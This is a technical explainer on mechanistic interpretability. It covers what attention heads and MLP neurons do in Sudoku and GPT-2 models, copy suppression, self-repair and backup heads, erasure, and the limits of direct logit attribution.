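### Heads that enforce the rules of Sudoku

A head's function can also be to lower a set of logits that depends on the state of a game. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 tokens that each place a particular digit in a particular cell, plus a few markers. In Sudoku, a digit may appear only once in each row, column and 3×3 box. Once a column contains a 5, a useful head would lower the logit of every token that places another 5 in that column. A negative copy score would measure only the head's effect on the logit of the token it attends to.

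Many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one region of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. For such a head, Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged its contribution to the logits of each digit in each column, separately for puzzles where the column already contained the digit and puzzles where it didn't. The head lowered the digit's logits throughout the column when the digit was present and raised them when it was absent. This comparison is well chosen because it distinguishes the head from one that always lowers the logits for 5, which would give the same result in both cases.

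They then replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the change in the logits of illegal placements.

| Region the head covers | Change in that region | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Illegal moves became more likely only in the region that the ablated head covers, which agrees with the attributions. The ablation tested only three of the model's 64 heads, so it doesn't show how many of the others work this way.

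### The shape of a neuron's logit effects

An MLP neuron is simpler to score than a head because it always writes in the same direction. Its input determines only its activation, the number that multiplies this direction. If $w$ is the neuron's vector of output weights, then $w \cdot u_t$ is its direct effect on the logit of token $t$ per unit of activation, ignoring the final LayerNorm. Computing this for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a list of about 50,000 numbers for each neuron, whereas a head has a matrix.

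Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. Over 100 million tokens of text, 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models. From patterns in the neurons' weights, they identified several roles, including raising or lowering the probability that the next token belongs to a particular set.

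We can recognise such roles from the distribution of a neuron's logit effects. The mean has no effect on the probabilities. The variance measures how much the effects differ between tokens, and so how strongly the neuron can change the prediction directly. Skew is positive if the distribution has a long tail of raised tokens and negative if it has a long tail of lowered ones. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, measures how much of the variance comes from a few extreme values.

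| Idealised neuron | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Raises 1% of tokens equally, leaves the rest alone | 9.8 | 98 |
| Lowers 1% of tokens equally, leaves the rest alone | −9.8 | 98 |
| Raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half equally | 0 | 1 |
| Effects follow a normal distribution | 0 | 3 |

A neuron with high kurtosis therefore acts on a small set of tokens, and the sign of the skew shows whether it promotes or suppresses them. High variance with low kurtosis suggests a neuron that divides the vocabulary into two large groups. In a real neuron, the effects on the remaining tokens also vary, so the values are less extreme than in the table.

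The Sudoku model contains neurons that come close to the first row. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the last layer that activate when only one digit is possible in a particular cell. Per unit of activation, such a neuron raises the logits of all nine placements in its cell by 3.00 on average and lowers those in other cells by about 0.03. If these were the only two values, the skew would be 8.8 and the kurtosis 79.

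Kniazev and Fijalkow describe the 3.00 as the boost from an active neuron, but ablating the neuron (or both neurons, for the ten cells that have two) lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4. The two figures are consistent if the typical activation is close to 4. This is plausible because they selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3 higher when only one digit was possible. We have to multiply an effect computed from weights by a realistic activation before we can compare it with the effect of an ablation.

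These neurons affect which cell the model fills rather than which digit it places there. Before the last MLP layer, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.8% of cases, and the neuron raises the logits of all nine by nearly the same amount. A logit difference between two digits in the same cell would therefore miss almost all of the neuron's effect. Ablating the neuron lowers the probability of the correct placement by 0.59, because the model switches to a different cell.

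A few unrelated tokens with unusually long unembedding vectors can produce high kurtosis, so checking whether the affected tokens have anything in common still requires reading them. The statistics also don't measure when the neuron is active. A neuron that raises the logits of years might respond to dates or to almost any text.

A neuron with low variance can still be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which compares five models, reports that ablating universal neurons significantly increases the models' loss, and that those in the first layer have a disproportionate effect on the output. Much of the first-layer neurons' effect is probably indirect, so these statistics would miss it. Other neurons barely favour any token but change the scale of the final LayerNorm, which changes the logits of the whole vocabulary.

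## Judging whether a high score means a narrow function

A head with a copy score of 97% can copy names, but it may do many other things as well. Anyone who claims that it specialises in names has to look for those other things. Four checks do this, in rough order of effort:

1. Compute the same score for every other head. If many heads score as high, the score doesn't set this one apart.
2. Compute the head's copy score on control tokens that aren't names.
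3. Score the head for functions other than copying.
4. Run the model on ordinary text, find the places where the head changes the output most, and count how many of them fit the description.

The last check takes the most work, but it is the only one that takes account of where the head attends.

### Two heads with the same score

Suppose two heads both score 0.97 on names, and we run the same test on 500 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The figures in this example are invented.

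| Hypothetical head | Score on names | Score on arbitrary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Head A copies almost anything, and names happen to be among the tokens it copies. Only head B is specific to names.

Even head B may be broader than the table suggests. If 20 of the 500 arbitrary tokens are cities and B copies all of them, they add only 0.04 to its score on those 500 tokens. A random control will detect a head that copies everything, but it can easily miss one that copies names and one other category. Scoring cities, surnames, brands and months separately would reveal such a head. The categories closest to first names matter most, since a head that copies "Mary" is more likely to copy "Paris" than "although".

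A low control score can also mean that the control tokens are hard to copy. Elhelo and Geva found that the best head for names in GPT-2 xl ranks the right name first 92% of the time, while the best head for common words ranks the right word first only 52% of the time. In Pythia 6.9B, the figures are 96% and 53%. Common words probably score lower because they have more variants, such as plurals and capitalised forms, that can rank above the right word. In the example, head A's 0.95 rules this out because it shows that a head can copy the control tokens. Checking this in a real model means looking at every head's control score.

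Head A might still specialise in practice. If it attends almost only to names on real text, it copies almost only names there, even though its OV matrix would copy any token. And if head B mostly attends to other tokens, copying names could be a small part of what it does.

### Counting relations per head

Scoring other functions is harder because somebody has to list them first. Elhelo and Geva scored heads on 20 relations and found that each of the three name movers and two negative name movers in GPT-2 small implements many relations besides copying or suppressing names. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads that copy names also turn a year into the next one, turn a country into its capital or language, or copy words in general.

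Their results for six larger models use the same 15% threshold and cover both the second and third checks. The last column gives the share of heads with relations from more than one category (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic or translation), out of all heads that implement or suppress at least one relation.

| Model | Heads that copy names | Heads that copy common words | Heads with several categories |
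|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 71 | 35 | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 25 | 15 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 11 | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 9 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 1 | 11% |

GPT-2 xl has 71 heads that copy names but only 35 that copy common words, so at least 36 of the name-copying heads don't copy common words. In Llama-3.1 70B, at least 13 of the 14 name-copying heads don't. Many name-copying heads therefore look more like head B than head A, though some may fail on common words only because those words are harder to copy.

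Elhelo and Geva use the last column to support their finding that smaller models tend to have more relations on one head, with Llama-3.1 8B as an exception. But the share in that column falls only between model families. It is the same for both Pythia models, and the same for both Llama models, although the larger Llama is about nine times the size of the smaller. The families also differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture, any of which could explain the drop. Size may still matter, but this table is weak evidence that it does.

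A count of relations can also overstate how many different things a head does. A head that reads a country and writes anything associated with it would count as both a capital head and a language head, though one could reasonably call that a single function. The scores are also more informative than the count, because with a threshold of 15%, a head that copies 92% of names and gets 16% of capitals right would count as implementing both relations equally.

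Another of their measures of breadth needs no list of relations. For every token in the vocabulary, they found the single token that the head promotes most, then counted the different tokens this produced. A head that always promotes the same token would produce just one. A head that capitalised every word would produce about 25% of GPT-2 xl's vocabulary, and head A from the example would probably produce most of it. In both GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, the share of the vocabulary that a head produces generally falls from the early layers to the late ones, with a slight rise at the end. Late heads therefore tend to map many inputs to a fairly small set of outputs.

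### The same heads on a different task

If a head takes part in a second task that has nothing to do with names, its function is broader than copying names. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for such a task. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on the task they chose. They began by finding the IOI circuit again in the larger model.

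In their second task, Colored Objects, the model reads a description of three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to say what colour the pencil is. Each prompt starts with one solved example. Like IOI, the task requires the model to choose among several candidates in the text and copy one of them, though the sentences look nothing like those of IOI.

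Merullo and colleagues ranked the heads by path patching at each stage of each circuit and kept the top 2%. The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. Two random sets of heads, each the size of one circuit, would share about two of the model's 384 heads. The IOI circuit also has three inhibition heads and a negative mover head. In their place, the colour circuit has three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information from the question about which object it refers to.

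They admit that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, and a cutoff other than 2% would give a different figure. Still, high overlap is not inevitable. They point out that the circuit Hanna and colleagues described for comparing years shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

The shared heads include most of those that write the answer. Heads 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5 copy names in IOI and colours in the other task, although 18.5 matters more for names and 15.14 is the most important head for colours. A researcher who had studied only IOI could easily have concluded that these heads specialise in names. Merullo and colleagues call them "mover heads", which is a safer label because it doesn't specify what the heads move.

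A head can also be active on a task without being part of the circuit for it. The three inhibition heads respond to the colour prompts, but they attend to the right colour as much as to the wrong ones, so their signal doesn't help the model choose. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to act as they do on IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Even the heads that differ between the circuits can therefore have much the same function in both tasks.

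The name movers of GPT-2 small also have a role outside IOI. When a prompt contradicts a well-known fact, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 promote the prompt's version, while 10.7 and 11.10 suppress it. These prompts needn't contain a person's name, which suggests that the five heads copy or suppress something broader than names, but we can't tell how broad from a second narrow task.

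### What head 10.7 does on ordinary text

The most thorough attempt to describe everything a head does is McDougall and colleagues' study of head 10.7. The head's main function, which they call copy suppression, is to lower the logit of a token that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes other words, including the correct "war", more likely. On IOI, it lowers the logit of Mary in the same way when the name movers predict it.

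The sampled cases, 80% of which fit this description, came from the 5% of places in OpenWebText where the head reduced the model's loss most. These places account for half of the total reduction. A case counted as copy suppression only if the same token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before head 10.7, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In one such case, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier components predict "Adobe" again, and the correct next word is "passwords".

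This sample contains only cases where the head helped. In the paper's measurements, head 10.7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, so the 80% figure leaves out a large part of what the head does.

McDougall and colleagues also used the weights to check whether the head attends to the token being predicted. On the query side of the QK matrix, they used the unembedding vector of one token to represent a confident prediction of that token. On the key side, they used the first MLP's output for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the head would attend most to the predicted token itself.

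Because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, the head might simply attend to whatever resembles its query. The match was much weaker in a test that used the first MLP's output on both the query and key sides, which supports the paper's claim that the head responds specifically to predictions.

The evidence is less clear on real text. The researchers took the tokens that received most attention in cases where the head was useful, and kept only the part of the key input that points along the first MLP's output for that token. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21, and the change lowered it by a median of 0.09, so the head evidently also uses other information about the attended token.

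### How they arrived at 76.9%

The 76.9% is the share of head 10.7's effect that survives when only copy suppression is left. To measure it, McDougall and colleagues removed two things:

- **Attention to other tokens.** At each position, they ranked the tokens in the context by how strongly the earlier components predicted them as the next token. They kept what the head wrote from the top 5% and replaced the rest with averages.
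- **Other outputs.** From each remaining token, they kept only the part of the head's output that points along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowered the token's logit.

In the "love" example, the head can still attend to "love" and lower its logit, but it can't do anything else.

They compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero if they are identical. The share explained is

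$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is an average over OpenWebText, and "head removed" means replacing the head's whole direct effect with an average. If removing the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the share would be 77%. The actual share rises to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

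Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only the output preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part therefore comes from effects of the head's output other than lowering the attended token's logit. Some of these effects are closely related to that suppression. On real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but not the most suppressed, in 42% of cases. In 90% of those, the head suppressed a variant of the token more, such as "Pier" for "pier", "devices" for "device" or "driving" for "drive". For this reason, McDougall and colleagues suggest calling the function semantic copy suppression.

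This may also help explain why Elhelo and Geva found so many relations in the same head. A head that suppresses "bigger" when it attends to "big" would pass a test for suppressing comparatives. Elhelo and Geva's test would count that as a separate relation, but McDougall and colleagues would count it as part of the same function.

The description also has exceptions. The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "to". The study also doesn't explain when the head suppresses a token strongly or weakly.

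### How much the 76.9% establishes

Head 10.7's share looks less impressive next to the results for other heads. McDougall and colleagues ran similar tests on every head in layers 9 to 11. Head 10.7 had the highest share, but many others had more than 50%, even though few of them suppress copying. The method therefore preserves much of a typical late head's effect, so 50% is a more realistic baseline than zero.

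KL divergence is also a lenient measure because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the stripped-down head reproduced 52% of every logit change and missed the other 48%, the remaining divergence would be 0.48² ≈ 0.23 of the original, and the share explained would be 77%. The true pattern is surely less uniform, but a share of 76.9% doesn't mean the mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the size of the head's output.

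Other measures give quite different figures for the same head.

| What the test measures | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in the output distribution (KL divergence) | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss, counting gains against losses | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, allowing for related words and adjusting each token | 61% |

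The 82% is high partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring the sign prevents this and lowers the figure to 45%. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many places where the head isn't very useful.

For the last two rows, they tested the account of attention more strictly. They recomputed the head's attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that predicts that token, and left the head's output unrestricted, instead of letting the head attend as usual and then filtering the result. The 61% version also fits a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary, so it is a much more flexible description than the original.

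The researchers say this test clearly shows the head has other important functions, but not all the failures are evidence of that. In 39 of the 57 worst cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word, and the researchers suspect it was suppressing a copy that their projection had failed to detect. Some of the unexplained effect is therefore probably copy suppression that the description doesn't capture precisely.

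The evidence therefore supports copy suppression well as head 10.7's main function, but not as its only one. The study is still the best example of how to support a claim about everything a head does, because it tests the description on text that the researchers didn't write for the test and reports how much the description leaves out.

It also shows that someone who studies a head on only one task can mistake a detail of that task for part of the head's function. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that lower the logit of the token an induction head would predict in a repeated sequence, and these looked like a separate type. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both this behaviour and suppression of the right name on IOI. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 scored highest in GPT-2 small on both.

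The result doesn't necessarily hold for every negative head. When McDougall and colleagues used ordinary text instead of IOI and added two Llama-2 models, they found that some heads do only one of the two things and that copy suppression heads are weaker in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that the negative mover head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name on IOI and lowers the wrong answer's logit, which helps the model.

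### Whether a head is the right unit

All of these checks assume that it makes sense to assign a function to a single head, which might not be true. The transformer's designers chose to divide attention into heads, but training could spread one function over several heads or pack several functions into one.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, tested this on ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Each of its layers has 12 heads, and together they produce 768 numbers for each patch of the image. For each of these numbers, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's prediction. They then added up the contributions within each head and measured how unevenly the 12 totals were distributed, using the Hoyer index:

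$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \dfrac{\sum_i |c_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

Here $c_i$ is the total for head $i$, and $n$ is 12. The index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if a single head contributes everything. If one head contributed 5 and the other 11 contributed 1 each, the index would be 0.32.

For comparison, Melander and colleagues divided the same 768 numbers into random groups and computed the index again. If heads were meaningful units, a few should dominate on any image, and the index should be clearly higher for real heads than for random groups. It was only slightly higher, and the difference was well within the variation between images. The individual numbers were much more uneven than the heads, so the ones that mattered for an image were scattered across heads. The paper concludes that heads are "minimally specialized".

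The random groups make this a good comparison, because summing many numbers evens out the totals however they are grouped. But the index measures whether a few heads dominate on a given image, not whether each head has a narrow function. If 12 heads each detected a different feature and every image contained all 12 features, the heads could contribute equally and the index would be zero, despite perfect specialisation. ViT-B also classifies images, and a model that predicts text may distribute computation across its components differently. The result gives reason to doubt that heads are the natural unit, but it doesn't contradict the findings on head 10.7.

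The right unit to label could be smaller than a head. McDougall and colleagues reduced the output of head 10.7 to a single direction for each attended token, and these directions accounted for most of the head's effect by their measure. One could label those directions as copy suppression and leave the rest of the head unlabelled.

It could also be larger. Llama-3.1 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value weights. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often implement the same relations, and they suggest this might also explain why Llama-3.1 8B has so few heads with several categories.

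Even heads that share no weights can be hard to separate. If two heads always had identical attention patterns, only the sum of their OV matrices would affect the model. Swapping half of one matrix with half of the other would leave that sum, and so every prediction, unchanged, but it might greatly change each head's copy score. Real heads never attend identically, but on IOI the name movers all attend mostly to Mary. For heads like these, the copy score of the summed OV matrices is worth computing as well as the separate scores.

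## Checking a score against interventions

We can use a head's score to predict something about the effect of removing the head. We test that prediction by comparing the score with the head's direct and total effects on the same prompts. The two effects agree if the head only contributes directly to the answer's logit and no later component changes its output when the head is removed.

They often don't. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap for the logit of the correct next token:

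$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit after ablating a head and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The gap is a net figure. Suppose the ablation also removes information that a later head uses, which lowers the logit by another 0.4, while other components make up 0.7. The gap is still 0.3. A gap of zero can therefore result from two large changes that cancel, and finding out which components' outputs changed requires comparing their own contributions before and after the ablation.

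### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, expecting the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits. From this result alone, one would conclude that the heads with the clearest copying behaviour in the model hardly matter.

They then repeated their path patching on the ablated model to see which heads were now writing the answer, and picked the eight with the largest direct effect, the backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names, and two copy John's name.

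Some of the recovery comes from heads that normally lower Mary's logit. When the name movers no longer predict Mary, head 10.7 suppresses Mary less, so Mary's logit is higher than it would otherwise be.

To detect redundancy, we have to remove components together as well as one at a time. If two heads can each add 2 to the logit difference, but the second acts only when the first hasn't, then removing either one leaves the logit difference unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 2. The MLPs of GPT-2 small show a similar pattern. The model can still perform the task without any single MLP after the first, but Wang and colleagues found that it can't without all eleven.

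Ablating a head while holding the later heads at their original outputs is another way to tell whether the head is redundant or unimportant. If the logit difference falls sharply in this test but barely changes in an ordinary ablation, the later heads are compensating.

### Why anything takes over

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 develops backup components because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind trained without dropout. Dropout may encourage backups in GPT-2, but models can develop them without it.

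One study compared each attention and MLP layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with the effect of ablating the layer, using prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

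In the worked examples, ablating one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the first one to do it removes the signal that triggers the others. If that head is missing, the signal remains and triggers the next capable head, so no head would be a dedicated backup. Some evidence from GPT-2 small supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. The backup heads also copy names on some ordinary text, with nothing ablated.

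The explanation doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. But the explanation does change how we should read a backup head's small attribution on IOI. Such a head can have a high copy score because it really does copy names, yet contribute little on these sentences because other heads have already copied the name.

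### Repair on ordinary text

IOI sentences are all alike, so the repair seen there might be specific to that task. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model, in several model families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so that ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

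For some heads in Pythia-410M, direct effect and ablation effect had no clear relationship across tokens, even though the direct effects were substantial. Correcting for repair with a fixed percentage therefore wouldn't make sense, even for a single head.

A few neurons in the last MLP layer often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the single most helpful neuron restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The most helpful neurons vary between tokens, though. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

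Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed groups of components from a newly trained model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Each component was a single MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head, which is one of the 64 numbers the head passes from the source position. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest attributions lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42–50% of the sum of their attributions. According to Oskin, this shortfall occurs because the remaining components then compute something different. LayerNorm probably contributes too, because Oskin measured the drop in a single logit.

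### LayerNorm's share of the repair

Rushing and Nanda's measurements also count the change of scale that makes attribution inexact in GPT-2 as self-repair, even though no component responds to the ablation. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation makes the final scale 2% smaller. The remaining 14.5 grows by about 0.3, so the logit falls by only 0.2, and more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired. If the head instead contributed 0.5 to a logit difference of 3, the same change of scale would restore only about 0.05.

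Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at about 30%, but they describe this figure in two ways. In their results it is 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. In their discussion it is up to about 30% of the self-repair. These would be equal only if repair were complete. If later components and LayerNorm together restored 60% of a head's direct effect, LayerNorm's 30% would be half of the repair. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to limit extreme values. They say the figure is best treated as a sign that the effect exists, and it is good evidence for that but poor evidence for any particular percentage.

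### Attribution that is right about the place

An intervention can also fail because of redundancy, even when attribution has located the right components. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the wrong plus or minus sign in a calculation came mostly from MLP layers in the last quarter of each of five models. Subtracting a single "sign direction" from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 held-out errors of one kind in Llama-3.3-70B. The same procedure corrected almost none in Phi-4, where attribution had located the source of the sign just as clearly.

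In Phi-4, about 15 layers write the sign, and the paper treats this redundancy as part of the reason the wrong sign is hard to overturn. But the wrong sign also led by a median of 17.8 logits in Phi-4, several times its lead in the other models. A lead that large would be hard to overturn even if a single layer had written it. Ablating progressively larger groups of these layers and measuring how much of the lead remains would help separate the two explanations.

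### Heads that work through other heads

Some heads matter a great deal to the answer, but mostly through their effect on other heads. The standard example is the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which steer the name movers' attention. None has a large direct effect on the IOI logit difference, so a search based on direct attribution would probably miss them.

Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the name movers by path patching the route from each earlier head into the name movers' query vectors. Patching any one of four heads clearly lowered the logit difference. When all four were patched together, the name movers attended more to John's first appearance and less to Mary.

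The S-inhibition heads provide the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first appearance. Wang and colleagues separated these signals using sentences in which one was present or reversed without the other. Both mattered, but position mattered more. Together they accounted for the whole difference in the name movers' attention to Mary and John.

The position signal comes from still earlier heads. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate token heads and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These earlier heads mostly contribute a position, so copy scores would be the wrong test for them.

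The token position we ablate also matters. The duplicate token heads act at John's second appearance, several tokens before the end of the sentence. If we ablated them only at the last position, we would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that they don't contribute.

A head can affect the logits indirectly through MLPs as well as through another head's attention. The late heads with zero attribution in the Gemma model, mentioned earlier, affect the sign through the MLPs that follow them. To find the route, one can ablate the head and then restore the original input to each later component suspected of using its output, one at a time. If restoring the MLPs' input brings back the original logit difference, the head was acting through the MLPs.

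### Erasure

Attribution treats a component's output as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end, but a later component can remove it. Suppose an early head adds 2 to Mary's lead over John, and a later head reads this output and subtracts 1.8 from that lead. If we ablate the early head, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the early head's total effect is only 0.2. Their attributions of 2 and −1.8 would suggest a strong promoter and a strong suppressor, even though together they barely change the lead.

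Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model built along the lines of GPT-2. To follow a head's output through the model, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the stream contains the whole output, and 0 means that it contains none.

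On 300 samples of the model's training text, the ratio for head 0.2 rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the next layer. It dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 91% of head 0.2's output.

The opposite directions could be a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to head 0.2. They subtracted head 0.2's output from what the six heads read through their value weights and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. This is strong evidence that the later heads read head 0.2's output and cancel it.

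The cancellation also appears in the attributions. For the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 samples, the contributions of head 0.2 and of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. The fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the contribution attributed to head 0.2, less than the 91% of the vector that they remove. Head 0.2 may therefore make a real contribution, though components after layer 2 may cancel some of the rest.

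### Four prompts that fool attribution

To exploit the problem, Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors aligned with head 0.2's output, and wrote prompts that those tokens would naturally complete. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with " bottom", whose logit is 1.07 higher than that of " top". The other three led to "State", "Church" and the double underscore of a Python method name. Head 0.2 had a large attribution on all four prompts.

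They replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times for each prompt. If the head had been using the cupboard to predict " bottom", its attribution should have fallen sharply. It hardly changed, because the head's output is much the same whatever its input. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of the four other heads they tested for comparison.

The test shows that head 0.2's contribution doesn't depend on the prompt. Concluding that the contribution has no effect on the output also requires the erasure measurements, because a constant push towards " bottom" could still affect the output. The four prompts don't indicate how often attribution fails in this way, because the researchers chose these tokens to suit the head.

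Averaging over paired prompts, as on the IOI task, would cancel a constant effect like this one. Janiak and colleagues recommend varying the prompts this way and also using activation patching. Oskin points out that they don't propose a corrected version of attribution.

Partial erasure is common between whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring outputs pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first, far less than the 91% in GELU-4L. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

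The pattern is absent from GPT-2 and Phi, and in the other families it is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. This is mildly reassuring for the IOI results, which concern late heads in GPT-2. But a total for a whole layer could hide the erasure of a single head, so it is still worth computing the projection ratio for any head with a surprisingly large attribution.

Erasure and self-repair can produce the same gap between direct and total effect. In the example with contributions of 2 and −1.8, ablating the first head produces 1.8 logits of what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure and count as self-repair. We can distinguish an erasing head from a backup head in the intact model, where the erasing head already lowers the answer's logit and the backup head has little effect on it.

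### Neurons that set the model's confidence

A component can change the probabilities without favouring any token, by changing the scale of the final LayerNorm. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that do this. Such a neuron has large output weights, but they point mostly in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. When the neuron is active, it increases the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the differences between logits shrink.

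For example, suppose the residual stream has three numbers. The first is Mary's unscaled logit, the second is John's, and the unembedding does not use the third. With RMSNorm and no learned gains, the stream (5, 3, 0) has a root mean square of 3.37, so Mary's logit exceeds John's by 2/3.37 = 0.59. If a neuron writes 6 into the third place, the root mean square rises to 4.83 and the difference falls to 0.41. The odds of Mary over John drop from 1.8 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1.

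The neuron's attribution is exactly zero for each logit and for their difference. Ablating it still changes the difference by 0.18 if the final normalisation scale is recomputed, but has no effect if the scale is held at its original value. The effect therefore comes from the change in scale.

Measuring the wrong outcome can also hide this kind of effect. The model ranks Mary above John with or without the neuron, so counting how often the top prediction changes would miss it. The model's loss, or the spread of its probabilities, is a better measure.

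### Too much credit for late layers

Attribution counts only what a component writes directly to the output, so it is biased towards components near the output. On IOI, it assigns the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers.

Oskin measured this bias on the model with GPT-2 small's architecture. The later half of the layers had about twice the total attribution of the earlier half, but removing its 16 highest-ranked components changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. The ratio of changed predictions was therefore 1.1, rather than the ratio of about 2 expected from attribution.

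These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one compares logits and the other compares how often the top token changes. The top token changes only when the damage to the logits exceeds its lead over the runner-up, so twice the damage needn't change twice as many predictions. The direction of the bias is still plausible, since attribution leaves out all effects that pass through later components. But Oskin reports that other models don't always show this bias, so a correction factor from this model shouldn't be applied to another.

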